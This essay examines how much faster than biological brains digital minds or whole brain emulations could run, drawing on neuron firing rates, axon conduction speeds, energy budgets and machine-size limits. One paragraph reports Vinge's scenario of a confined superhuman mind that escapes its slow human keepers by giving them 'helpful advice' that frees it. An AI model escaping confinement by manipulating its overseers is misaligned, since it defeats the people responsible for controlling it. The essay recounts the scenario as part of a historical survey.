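# How Much Faster Than Human Brains Could Digital Minds Run?

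## The claim that digital minds could think faster than people

Some writers have argued that digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could think thousands or millions of times faster than people. The best-known version of this claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a mind that is superhuman only in its speed. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. In the passage, which Milan transcribes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. One running a million times faster could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

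Each of these multiples is a speed-up factor, the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer produces in one second of clock time. A factor of 1 is real time, the pace of the biological brain. Subjective time, the time that passes for the emulated mind, equals clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor.

| Speed-up factor | Outside time per subjective year | Subjective time per outside second | Subjective time per eight-hour outside day |
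|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 36.5 days | 10 seconds | 3.3 days |
| 1,000× | 8.8 hours | 17 minutes | 333 days |
| 10,000× | 53 minutes | 2.8 hours | 9.1 years |
| 1,000,000× | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | 913 years |

Bostrom's examples are approximately right. At 10,000×, a book that takes ten hours to read takes 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon holds about four and a half years, a plausible length for a doctorate. At a million×, eight hours becomes 8 million hours, or about 913 years, slightly less than the millennium he gives. That count includes nights and weekends, so an emulation that needed neither off could fit in 4,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

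Much smaller speed advantages would still matter. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

### Brains, processors and emulations

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when enough arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre, the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to send a spike itself. The research group AI Impacts estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

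A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz). Conduction velocity is the speed at which a spike travels along the axon. Many axons in mammals have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps in it, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. *The Speed of Neurons* (Rennie, 2010) reports that spikes in these axons commonly travel at 10 to 120 metres per second.

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, which are electronic switches. A clock signal synchronizes them, and the clock rate is the number of clock cycles per second. A processor running at 2 gigahertz (GHz) completes two billion cycles per second, each lasting half a nanosecond.

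Bostrom (2003), a set of questions and answers on transhumanism, describes a way to transfer a mind from a brain to a computer, under the older name of uploading. Technicians would scan the brain's synaptic structure, for instance by slicing the brain and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. Neuroscientists would model how each kind of neuron turns incoming signals into spikes and how it changes with learning. A powerful computer would then run the whole network, connected to the outside world or a virtual one.

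Such a program normally advances in time steps. At each step, it computes the state of every neuron a short interval of brain time later, often 0.1 milliseconds, and delivers any new spikes. The delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron is a synaptic event. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, 10,000 steps make up a second of brain time. If the computer finishes them in one second, the emulation runs in real time, and if it finishes them in a millisecond, the emulation runs at 1,000×. The computer may also take far longer than a second. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, allowed for an artificial being on weak hardware that would be "literally slow".

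*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to match them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The paper gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up, while a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

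Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every speed-up factor for an emulated person is a projection. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues put work on emulating human brains at the proof-of-concept stage, with simulations near human scale that used heavily simplified neurons. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

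### Latency and throughput

A computer can be faster by having lower latency or higher throughput. Latency is the time from the start of an operation to its result, and throughput is the amount of work finished per second across all operations running at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one of them alone.

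Bostrom's claim concerns latency. A company that ran a thousand copies of an emulation in real time would get a thousand years of labour per calendar year, but no copy would finish a thought any sooner than a person does. The reading-group notes keep the two cases apart in the same way, as speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. (Bostrom's remaining category, quality superintelligence, covers minds that can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.)

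Extra throughput does not turn freely into speed because of serial depth, the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. Sotala gives the standard formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of the work can run in parallel, ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9 and a thousand give 19.6. The speed-up can't exceed 20 however many processors are added, because the remaining 5% still takes just as long. Sotala wrote that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from parallel hardware, so a machine with several orders of magnitude more power than a brain might run a mind only modestly faster. He thought the mind could use the surplus power to follow more trains of thought at once or weigh more considerations in each decision.

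The brain seems to use few sequential steps, which supports the case for fast emulation. In an excerpt that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom estimates that nothing the brain does in under a second can use much more than a hundred sequential operations, because neurons are too slow for more. A computation with few sequential steps and many simultaneous operations suits a parallel machine, provided the machine can complete each step quickly.

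### How the claim developed

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. Sotala describes a "speed explosion", and the earliest source he cites for it is a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In this scenario, digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and then need less time to design the next generation. The cycle continues until it reaches a bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the machines.

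Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the speed of thought in 1993 to argue that no one could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge called such fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and was not greatly impressed by it. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that rate would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner. He also doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce a single human insight.

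Bostrom adopted the distinction and the dog example. In *FAQ*, posted to a transhumanist mailing list, Bostrom (1998) defined weak superintelligence as a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed and supposed a factor of 1,000. The 2003 questions and answers repeat the example almost word for word. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) is about when computers would match the brain's processing power, not how much faster than a person a mind on such a computer would think. The figure of a million appears in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same main title as the later book. He wrote there that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, which is a claim about a component rather than a whole mind.

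In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson based his labour-market forecast on cheap copying of emulated minds, which he expected to push wages down while total wealth rose. His later book, *The Age of Em*, calls emulations "ems" and has them displace humans in most jobs. Speed has a larger role there. The organisers' summary of a talk Hanson gave about the book mentions ems that experience time up to a thousand times faster than humans, in a class hierarchy based on processing speed.

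Most of these numbers are suppositions. Bostrom introduces his thousand with an "if", and in the 2014 passage he describes what an emulation could do at ten thousand or a million times the brain's speed without deriving either figure. A few writers have tried to derive one. A comment under *True Sources of Disagreement* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that neurons dissipate about a million times the theoretical minimum heat per operation, so it ought to be possible to run a brain a million times faster without exotic computing. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* reaches the same figure from clock rates, assuming that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand cycles. The most prominent recent estimate is lower. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,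 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arrive at 10,000× by allowing a thousand transistor operations for each spike.

Estimates based on much the same hardware can differ a hundredfold, which suggests that they depend heavily on assumptions about how transistor speed translates into thinking speed.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Neurons and axons are slow. Bostrom gives a peak firing rate of about 200 Hz and a top conduction velocity of 120 metres per second.
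2. Electronic parts are far faster. His comparison is a processor at 2 GHz and signals that travel at the speed of light, which makes the gap ten million for the components and 2.5 million for the signals between them.
3. The hardware sets an emulation's pace, so that faster parts produce faster thought.
4. Engineers can build hardware that is fast enough, and somebody can afford to run it.
5. A mind that thinks faster gets more done.

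Each premise could be false even if the others are true, so what follows examines them one at a time. Measurement can settle the premises about component speeds, and disagreements about those speeds are small compared with the gap. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares say the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second, half of Bostrom's figure, but a factor of two hardly matters when the gap is a factor of ten million.

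The claim depends far more on the step from fast components to fast thought. If an emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, then at 1,000× the computer has 100 nanoseconds, or 200 cycles of a 2 GHz clock, to update every neuron and deliver every spike in each step. At 1,000,000× it has a tenth of a nanosecond, which is a fifth of one cycle. Coarser steps or purpose-built circuits might avoid this limit, but a conventional program on conventional processors could not reach Bostrom's higher figure, however many processors ran in parallel.

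Power and memory are a separate concern. A comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes one blogger's view that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers, and that its slowness is probably an efficient use of a small energy budget because it lets the brain make full use of an enormous memory. If that is right, evolution did not overlook an easy gain, and a faster brain would need more power and memory bandwidth.

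The last premise may be obviously true for some work, but the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes it for progress as a whole. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports his view that speeding up human thought cannot speed up progress much, because progress would soon be limited by slower processes.

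## How fast neurons fire compared with transistors

A neuron's speed depends on how long it takes to produce a spike and how soon it can produce another. Both depend on ions moving through channels in the cell's membrane, which takes milliseconds.

### The stages of a spike

A resting neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, partly by pumping sodium ions out. Spikes from other neurons push this voltage up or down, and their effects add together and fade with time. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman et al., 2023) gives about 25 milliseconds as the typical timescale of a cortical membrane, after which roughly 37% of an input's effect is left. Some inputs act in a more complicated way. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes the NMDA receptor, a channel at excitatory synapses that passes current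 for tens of milliseconds, with the size of the current depending on activity at neighbouring synapses.

If the voltage near the base of the axon crosses a threshold, sodium channels open, sodium ions rush in and the voltage shoots up. The sodium channels then shut, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage falls back. For the first 1 to 2 milliseconds, called the absolute refractory period, no stimulus can trigger a second spike. The sodium channels need 3 to 4 milliseconds to recover fully, and until they do, the neuron is in its relative refractory period and needs a stronger stimulus than usual to fire. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* took these figures from a physiology website, so they are typical values rather than a survey of neuron types.

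When the spike reaches a synapse, calcium enters the axon's tip and triggers the release of the chemical transmitter. Textbooks usually put the delay between the spike's arrival and the receiving cell's response at half a millisecond to a millisecond. Often the synapse releases no transmitter. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimates that an average neuron in human cortex makes 17,500 synapses and assumes that half of them fail on any given spike, leaving 8,750 that work.

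The first stage is usually the slowest, because a neuron with weak input may take a long time to reach its threshold. Even the half-millisecond delay at the synapse lasts as long as a million cycles of a 2 GHz processor.

### How often neurons fire

Refractory periods limit how fast neurons can fire. AI Impacts calculates a maximum of 250 to 1,000 Hz, or one spike every 1 to 4 milliseconds, but adds that unusual neurons might behave differently.

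Bostrom's peak of 200 Hz is a little below that ceiling. AI Impacts found the same number in an informal source, as the top of the range for a typical neuron, but gives such sources little weight because they lack references and disagree with one another. The recordings that Lennie cites are better evidence. In monkeys doing cognitive or sensory-motor tasks, neurons fired at up to 100 Hz, at least briefly. So 200 Hz seems a reasonable round number for a neuron firing fast, and is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of five.

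Average rates are far lower. The best human data come from patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median rate of 2.0 Hz across 1,854 units recorded while patients found their way around a virtual environment. The median was 1.5 Hz in the amygdala and 3.4 Hz in the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex at the side of the brain, where the busiest quarter of units fired at 8.6 Hz or more. Some units combine spikes from several cells that the electrode could not separate, so the rate for single neurons is probably lower still.

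Other human recordings also show low firing rates. According to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, average rates of 0.1 to 1.4 Hz are typical for human cortex, though some studies have found 4 to 7 Hz. During sleep, one group measured about 0.3 Hz in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 2 Hz in interneurons. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* describes much higher rates, with the cells typically recorded in patients firing tens to hundreds of times per second. That may be true of short bursts, but it does not fit a median of 2 Hz.

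Even the low figures are probably too high, because an electrode can only detect a neuron that fires. According to *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, the older method made the overestimate worse because experimenters pushed a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that was spiking vigorously. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the tip, so experimenters would not have needed to search if fast-firing neurons were common. Some neuroscientists have suggested that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent. AI Impacts therefore divides many published averages by about ten, and its best guess for the human brain is 0.1 to 2 Hz.

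These rates don't measure how precisely a neuron times its spikes. A neuron that fires once a second may still fire at a particular millisecond, and if that affects what other neurons do, an emulation has to reproduce that timing. Beniaguev argues that timing matters. In his simulations, a single neuron learned to fire at precise moments in response to particular patterns of input, provided that each incoming axon made several contacts with it and its dendrites (the branches that receive input) filtered the signals realistically. This is evidence that neurons could use millisecond timing, but it doesn't measure how precisely human neurons do so. Programmers chose the 0.1-millisecond time step used in many simulations, so it isn't a measurement of neurons' precision either.

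### Why average rates are so low

A neuron that can fire 200 times a second but averages about one spike a second is idle most of the time, mainly because spikes take energy. After each spike, the neuron and the cells that received its signal have to pump ions back across their membranes. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) attributes 47% of the energy used for signalling in rodent grey matter to the spikes themselves, 34% to the spikes' effects on receiving cells and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. One extra spike per neuron per second would raise oxygen consumption by 145 millilitres per hour for every 100 grams of grey matter.

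Lennie adapted the budget to the larger neurons of human cortex and ran it in reverse, to find out how many spikes the cortex can afford. Its glucose consumption supplies about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute. Half of that drives the ion pumps, and most of the pumps' share goes on resting voltages, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules per minute for spikes. Pumping back the ions moved by one spike takes 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons. The average rate, in spikes per neuron per second, is then

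3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16.

Lennie estimates that cortical neurons average one spike every six seconds. When he adjusted all the uncertain assumptions so that spikes use less energy, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. On his main estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex alone use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would make it use more than the whole body. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one cortical neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment.

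Later work lowered the estimated energy needed for a spike. Sodium flowing in while potassium flows out is partly wasted because the two currents cancel. The 2001 budget assumed that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters, a figure measured in the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced it with 1.24, measured in mammalian cortical neurons, and the share of signalling energy used for spikes fell from 47% to 21%. Lennie took his figure for the energy needed to propagate a spike from the older budget. Applying the same correction to that figure reduces the total energy per spike by about a quarter and raises his average from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, still well below one. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that the budgets also underestimate the energy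 needed to recycle the vesicles that hold transmitter, which could bring the average back down.

Howarth and colleagues assume an average of 4 Hz in their energy budget, which is consistent with Lennie's result because their budget describes rats. Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while human cortex consumes glucose at about a third of the rat's rate.

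The energy budget and the electrode recordings rely on different measurements, and they roughly agree once the recordings are corrected for silent cells. An average of about 1 Hz is therefore, if anything, too high for human cortex. But this average reflects limited energy, and is a poor guide to how quickly a neuron can respond to a strong input.

### Four ratios

Each of these biological figures gives a different ratio when set against a 2 GHz processor.

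| Biological figure | Ratio | Question that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 200 Hz | 10 million | How many clock cycles pass between two spikes of a neuron that is firing hard? |
| Average rate, 1 Hz | 2 billion | How many clock cycles pass for each spike of an average neuron? |
| Spike timing, 1 ms | 2 million | How many clock cycles fit into the window in which a spike has to fall? |
| Time step, 0.1 ms | 200,000 | How many clock cycles does a real-time simulation have for each step? |

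The first, Bostrom's ratio, compares a typical neuron's maximum firing rate with a processor's maximum clock speed, which is a fair comparison of components.

The figure of 2 billion is the most impressive but the least relevant to speed of thought, since an average firing rate of 1 Hz doesn't mean that a neuron takes a second to do anything. The average rate does matter for estimating workload, because a program that delivers only the spikes that occur has 200 times fewer to deliver at an average of 1 Hz than if every neuron fired at 200 Hz.

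For an emulation, the last two ratios are the relevant ones, because the program updates every neuron at every step, even those that are not firing. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds on a 2 GHz clock, the highest possible speed-up would be 200,000×, and only if the machine finished each step in a single cycle. If a step took 1,000 cycles, the limit would be 200×. Bostrom's ratio is 50 times higher than the time-step ratio, even before accounting for the work in each step.

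A single transistor switches faster than the clock, because signals pass through a chain of transistors within each cycle. Using the transistor's switching time instead of the clock cycle would make all four ratios larger, but the processor normally has to wait for the end of the cycle before it can use the result.

### Is a neuron more like a switch or a network?

A more serious objection to these ratios is that a spike and a clock cycle involve different amounts of computation. A transistor turns on or off, whereas a cortical neuron combines thousands of inputs over tens of milliseconds. If one neuron does the work of a large circuit, the raw ratio exaggerates the processor's advantage.

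Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much work that is in a study first published in 2021. They fed random input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the fifth layer of rat cortex and recorded its spikes over more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict whether the model would fire in each millisecond. They measured the neuron's complexity by the size of the network needed for a good match.

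As an initial check, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a much simpler model that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The detailed model was much harder to imitate. Fully connected networks failed, and the first network to succeed had seven layers, each 128 channels wide, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. With those removed from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could match it.

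Later work suggests that the size of the network depended as much on the type of network as on the neuron. The seven-layer version had roughly 10 million adjustable parameters. Spieler and colleagues designed a network with slowly fading internal memories, which are closer to the way a membrane behaves, and reached the same accuracy with about 53,000 parameters. A variant that first summed neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch does, needed only about 8,000. The number of layers needed is also uncertain. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that Beniaguev's results were close to their best with four layers, and uses four in its own version.

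A cortical neuron is much more than a switch, though the claim that it is equivalent to a deep network with millions of parameters now looks too strong. Even the smaller estimate is limited, because all these networks imitate a model of a rat neuron rather than a living cell, and the model may leave out things that matter. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and rules for changing synapses among the features that an emulation might need, but regard the question as open. Complex neurons may also save work elsewhere. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes that artificial networks do more computation inside each unit so that they use less energy moving data between units.

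The imitations run much faster than the models they copy. Beniaguev reports a gain of several orders of magnitude, and Dataconomy's *AI mirrors the brain's processing and is quietly changing human vocabulary* (2025) reports a 4,200-fold gain for NOBLE, a newer system from Caltech and Cedars-Sinai. These gains are relative to slow simulations, not living neurons.

By a rough calculation, the neuron's complexity cancels nearly all of the raw 2-million-fold advantage for one-millisecond timing on a strictly sequential machine. Suppose a 2 GHz processor does one multiplication per cycle, and imitating a neuron for one millisecond takes one multiplication per parameter. With 10 million parameters, the processor would need 5 milliseconds, so it would run a single neuron at a fifth of real time. With 53,000 parameters it would run the neuron at about 38 times real time, and with 8,000 at 250 times.

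Most of those multiplications can run in parallel, however. In the seven-layer network, the layers have to run in order, but the 128 channels within each layer can run at the same time. A complex neuron therefore adds far more to the hardware an emulation needs than to the minimum time for each step. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed a thousand transistor operations per spike in their estimate. That is far too low as a total, since even the smallest of these networks does 8,000 multiplications per millisecond and each multiplication uses many transistors, but it is more plausible as a count of operations that must happen one after another.

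## How fast signals travel in brains and in computers

An emulation must also carry spikes from one neuron to another, and the time this takes depends on distance as well as on components. Bostrom's ratio of 2.5 million for signal speeds is based on 120 metres per second, the speed of the fastest nerve fibres in the body, which run outside the brain. The ratio also does not account for the size of the machine.

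### How a spike moves along an axon

A spike starts when sodium ions rush in near the base of the axon. Some of their charge spreads along the inside of the axon and raises the voltage of the next stretch of membrane until the sodium channels there open too. Each stretch sets off the next, so the spike keeps its full size however far it goes. It doesn't turn back because the sodium channels behind it have become inactive, as *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction* explains.

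In a bare axon, every stretch of membrane has to go through this cycle. Charge spreads more easily along a thicker axon, but the spike's speed rises only with about the square root of the diameter. The squid giant axon is half a millimetre thick and carries spikes at roughly 22 metres per second, according to *A computational study of the impact of inhomogeneous internodal lengths*. By the same rule, a bare axon would need to be about 14 millimetres thick to reach 120 metres per second.

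Vertebrates get high speeds from much thinner fibres because a fatty sheath called myelin covers them. Myelin raises the electrical resistance of the membrane, so the signal spreads further along the axon. It also lowers the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage, and *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology* treats this as the more important effect. The sodium channels gather at gaps in the sheath called nodes of Ranvier, which are about a thousandth of a millimetre long, and the axon regenerates the spike only there. A myelinated axon can be ten or more times faster than a bare one of the same size. It also uses less energy, since it has less sodium to pump out afterwards.

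The usual description of the spike as jumping from node to node is a simplification. In *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit*, Cohen, Popovic and colleagues (2020) recorded voltages along the axons of rat cortical neurons and found that current also flows through a layer of fluid, about 12 nanometres thick, between the axon and its sheath. The sharp voltage change at each node runs ahead of a weaker wave in the membrane under the sheath.

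With myelin, speed rises in direct proportion to diameter. Innocenti (2017), in *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, gives the formula

V = (5.5 / *g*) × *d*,

where V is the speed in metres per second, *d* is the axon's inner diameter in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and *g* is the ratio of its inner to its outer diameter. Since *g* is usually about 0.7, each micrometre of diameter adds roughly 8 metres per second.

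Textbook ranges for conduction velocity usually run from 0.5 to 120 metres per second. *Preclinical Evidence for the Role of Botulinum Neurotoxin A* gives 0.5 to 10 for bare axons and up to 120 for myelinated ones. The fastest fibres are the thick myelinated ones linking the spinal cord to the muscles. The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous but how long does it really take to think* gives 70 to 120 for these. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice, cites an estimate of about 0.2 metres per second for thin bare axons in the cortex, so the bottom of the textbook range may be too high for the brain.

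Probably no axon in the human brain carries signals as fast as 120 metres per second. The electron-microscope study *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* searched human tissue for the thickest fibres and found none wider than 9 micrometres. Innocenti's formula gives a speed of about 70 metres per second for a fibre of that size, and a speed of 120 would require an inner diameter of about 15 micrometres.

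### Speeds measured inside the human brain

The best human measurements come from people with severe epilepsy, because surgeons implant electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures start. Doctors can use these electrodes to send a brief pulse of current into one area and time the response in another. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2021), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, collected 774,445 such responses from 780 patients. The timing of each response depends on both the travel time along the axons and the reaction time of the receiving neurons, so they fitted a model to each response to separate the two.

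In patients older than 15, the median travel time was 10.2 milliseconds and the median speed was 3.9 metres per second, about a thirtieth of Bostrom's figure. The median path was 4.3 centimetres long. Signals between the two main language areas took 5 to 6 milliseconds, while a signal from one frontal area to another in the opposite hemisphere took 26 milliseconds. By comparison, a signal from the hand reaches the cortex in about 20 milliseconds, although it travels most of a metre.

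A smaller study got broadly similar speeds. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) tested 74 people aged 4 to 51. In adults, signals travelled at 3 to 6 metres per second in long-range fibres and 2 to 3 metres per second in the short fibres that link neighbouring folds of the cortex. Children's long-range fibres were about half as fast. These speeds underestimate conduction velocity because van Blooijs and colleagues timed the peak of the response, which includes the delay at the synapse. When Lemaréchal and colleagues calculated speeds from the peak in their own data, the median fell from 3.9 to 1.1 metres per second.

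*Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* reports a higher estimate of about 13 metres per second, based on how the start of the response varied with distance. However, distance explained less than 5% of the variation in timing, so this estimate is very uncertain. The lower estimates have weaknesses too. Lemaréchal and colleagues had no scans of their patients' nerve fibres, so they took path lengths from 79 healthy people, and their travel times depend on their model being right. A typical speed of 10 metres per second for long connections seems reasonable, though perhaps a little high.

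Typical speeds may understate what the brain can do when timing matters. In a task devised by Albert Poffenberger, a person sees a stimulus on one side and responds with one hand. If the stimulus and the hand are on opposite sides, the signal has to cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. According to Innocenti, the crossing adds only 3 to 5 milliseconds to the response, whereas the calculated delays for these connections are 10 milliseconds between prefrontal and motor areas and 12 to 13 between parietal areas. One explanation is that the fastest axons trigger the response before the others deliver their spikes. *The corpus callosum in primates* estimates crossing times of 3 to 9 milliseconds for the fastest axons and 11 to 38 for those of median thickness, which fits this explanation.

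The brain probably has so few fast fibres because they take up so much space. Doubling an axon's diameter doubles its speed but quadruples its cross-section, so making all the long connections ten times faster would require about a hundred times as much room for them. Most axons are about as thick in large brains as in small ones, and large brains only add a few thick fibres.

### Signals in electronic hardware

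Signals in electronic circuit boards typically travel at about half the speed of light, or 150,000 kilometres per second, according to *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Optical fibre is somewhat faster, at about 200,000 kilometres per second, because glass slows light by a third. Hanson divides the speed in circuit boards by the two ends of the biological range:

150,000,000 / 120 ≈ 1.25 million

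150,000,000 / 0.5 = 300 million.

He rounds these to "between one million and 300 million" and takes the ratio as the maximum speed-up for an emulation on brain-sized hardware if signal delays are the only limit. Hardware half as wide could run twice as fast. He treats the time needed to compute whether each neuron fires as a separate limit.

The lower end of Hanson's range is a much better guide than the upper end. A computer can delay a spike that would arrive early, but it can't correct for one that arrives late. If the emulation ran 300 million times faster than the brain, only the slowest fibres' spikes would arrive on time. Timing matters because, as Innocenti argues, axons do some of the brain's processing by reaching different targets after different delays. An emulation that has to preserve all those delays is limited by the fastest connections it copies. For a fibre that conducts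 at 70 metres per second, the ratio of signal speeds is about 2 million. At the median speed that Lemaréchal and colleagues measured, it is 38 million, but that figure applies only if spikes in faster fibres could arrive late without changing how the mind behaves.

### How large a brain or a computer could be

Bostrom uses the two signal speeds to work out how large a mind could be while still functioning as a single unit. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he requires that a signal can travel between any two parts of the system and back within 10 milliseconds. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way, in which a spike at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of

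(π / 6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres,

which is the limit that Bostrom gives for a biological brain.

Bostrom's limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, so a signal has to travel at 210,000 kilometres per second, or 0.7 times the speed of light, to cross it in 5 milliseconds. Bostrom must have used a lower speed here than the 300,000 kilometres per second he quotes just before. At the full speed of light, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across and have nearly three times the volume. The lower speed is more realistic, since it is close to that of light in optical fibre, and a factor of three makes little difference when his limits for brains and electronic systems are eighteen orders of magnitude apart.

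Bostrom's biological limit is more misleading, because slow axons constrain brain size even more than it implies. His figure of 0.11 cubic metres is 110 litres, or the volume of roughly 80 human brains, which suggests that our brains are well within the limit. But at 3.9 metres per second, a spike covers only 2 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, and a sphere of that width holds about 4 millilitres. At typical speeds, the median one-way trip in the human brain already takes longer than 10 milliseconds, so the brain does not meet Bostrom's standard.

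Signals in the planet-sized computer, however, would take up to 10 milliseconds to make a round trip, so a mind spread across it could not think much faster than a person if its thoughts depended on such trips. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg points out that the faster a system processes information, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside.

### How machine size limits the speed-up

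By the same reasoning, the maximum speed-up for a machine of any size is the time a signal takes to cross the brain divided by the time the corresponding signal takes in the machine. In an emulation running at 1,000×, for example, each signal has to arrive in a thousandth of the time it takes in the brain.

A spike travelling at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres, nearly the length of a human brain. A signal in optical fibre crosses a 100-metre machine hall in 0.5 microseconds, so the maximum speedup is 15 milliseconds divided by 0.5 microseconds, or 30,000×. In a device 10 centimetres wide, the crossing takes 0.5 nanoseconds and the maximum speedup is 30 million×. Both limits are five times lower if the emulation also has to match the fastest crossings between the hemispheres, which take about 3 milliseconds.

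| Width of machine | Time to cross at 200,000 km/s | Ceiling for a 15 ms brain delay | Ceiling for a 3 ms brain delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds | 30 million× | 6 million× |
| 2 metres | 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 million× | 300,000× |
| 100 metres | 0.5 microseconds | 30,000× | 6,000× |
| 10 kilometres | 50 microseconds | 300× | 60× |
| 1,000 kilometres | 5 milliseconds | 3× | 0.6× |

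Bostrom's 10,000× speedup would therefore be possible in a machine up to 300 metres wide on the more generous assumption, or up to 60 metres on the stricter one. His million× speedup would need a machine no wider than 3 metres, or 60 centimetres on the stricter assumption. An emulation spread across data centres in different cities could not come close to either speedup, although a separate emulation within each data centre could.

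These ceilings assume that the longest paths in the machine correspond to the longest paths in the brain. Lemaréchal and colleagues found delays of less than a millisecond within a single brain area. If a program put two neurons with a one-millisecond delay at opposite ends of the 100-metre hall, the ceiling would fall to 2,000×, so engineers would want to keep neighbouring neurons close together in the machine. The hall would also limit the emulation to 200× if every processor had to receive signals from all the others at each 0.1-millisecond time step.

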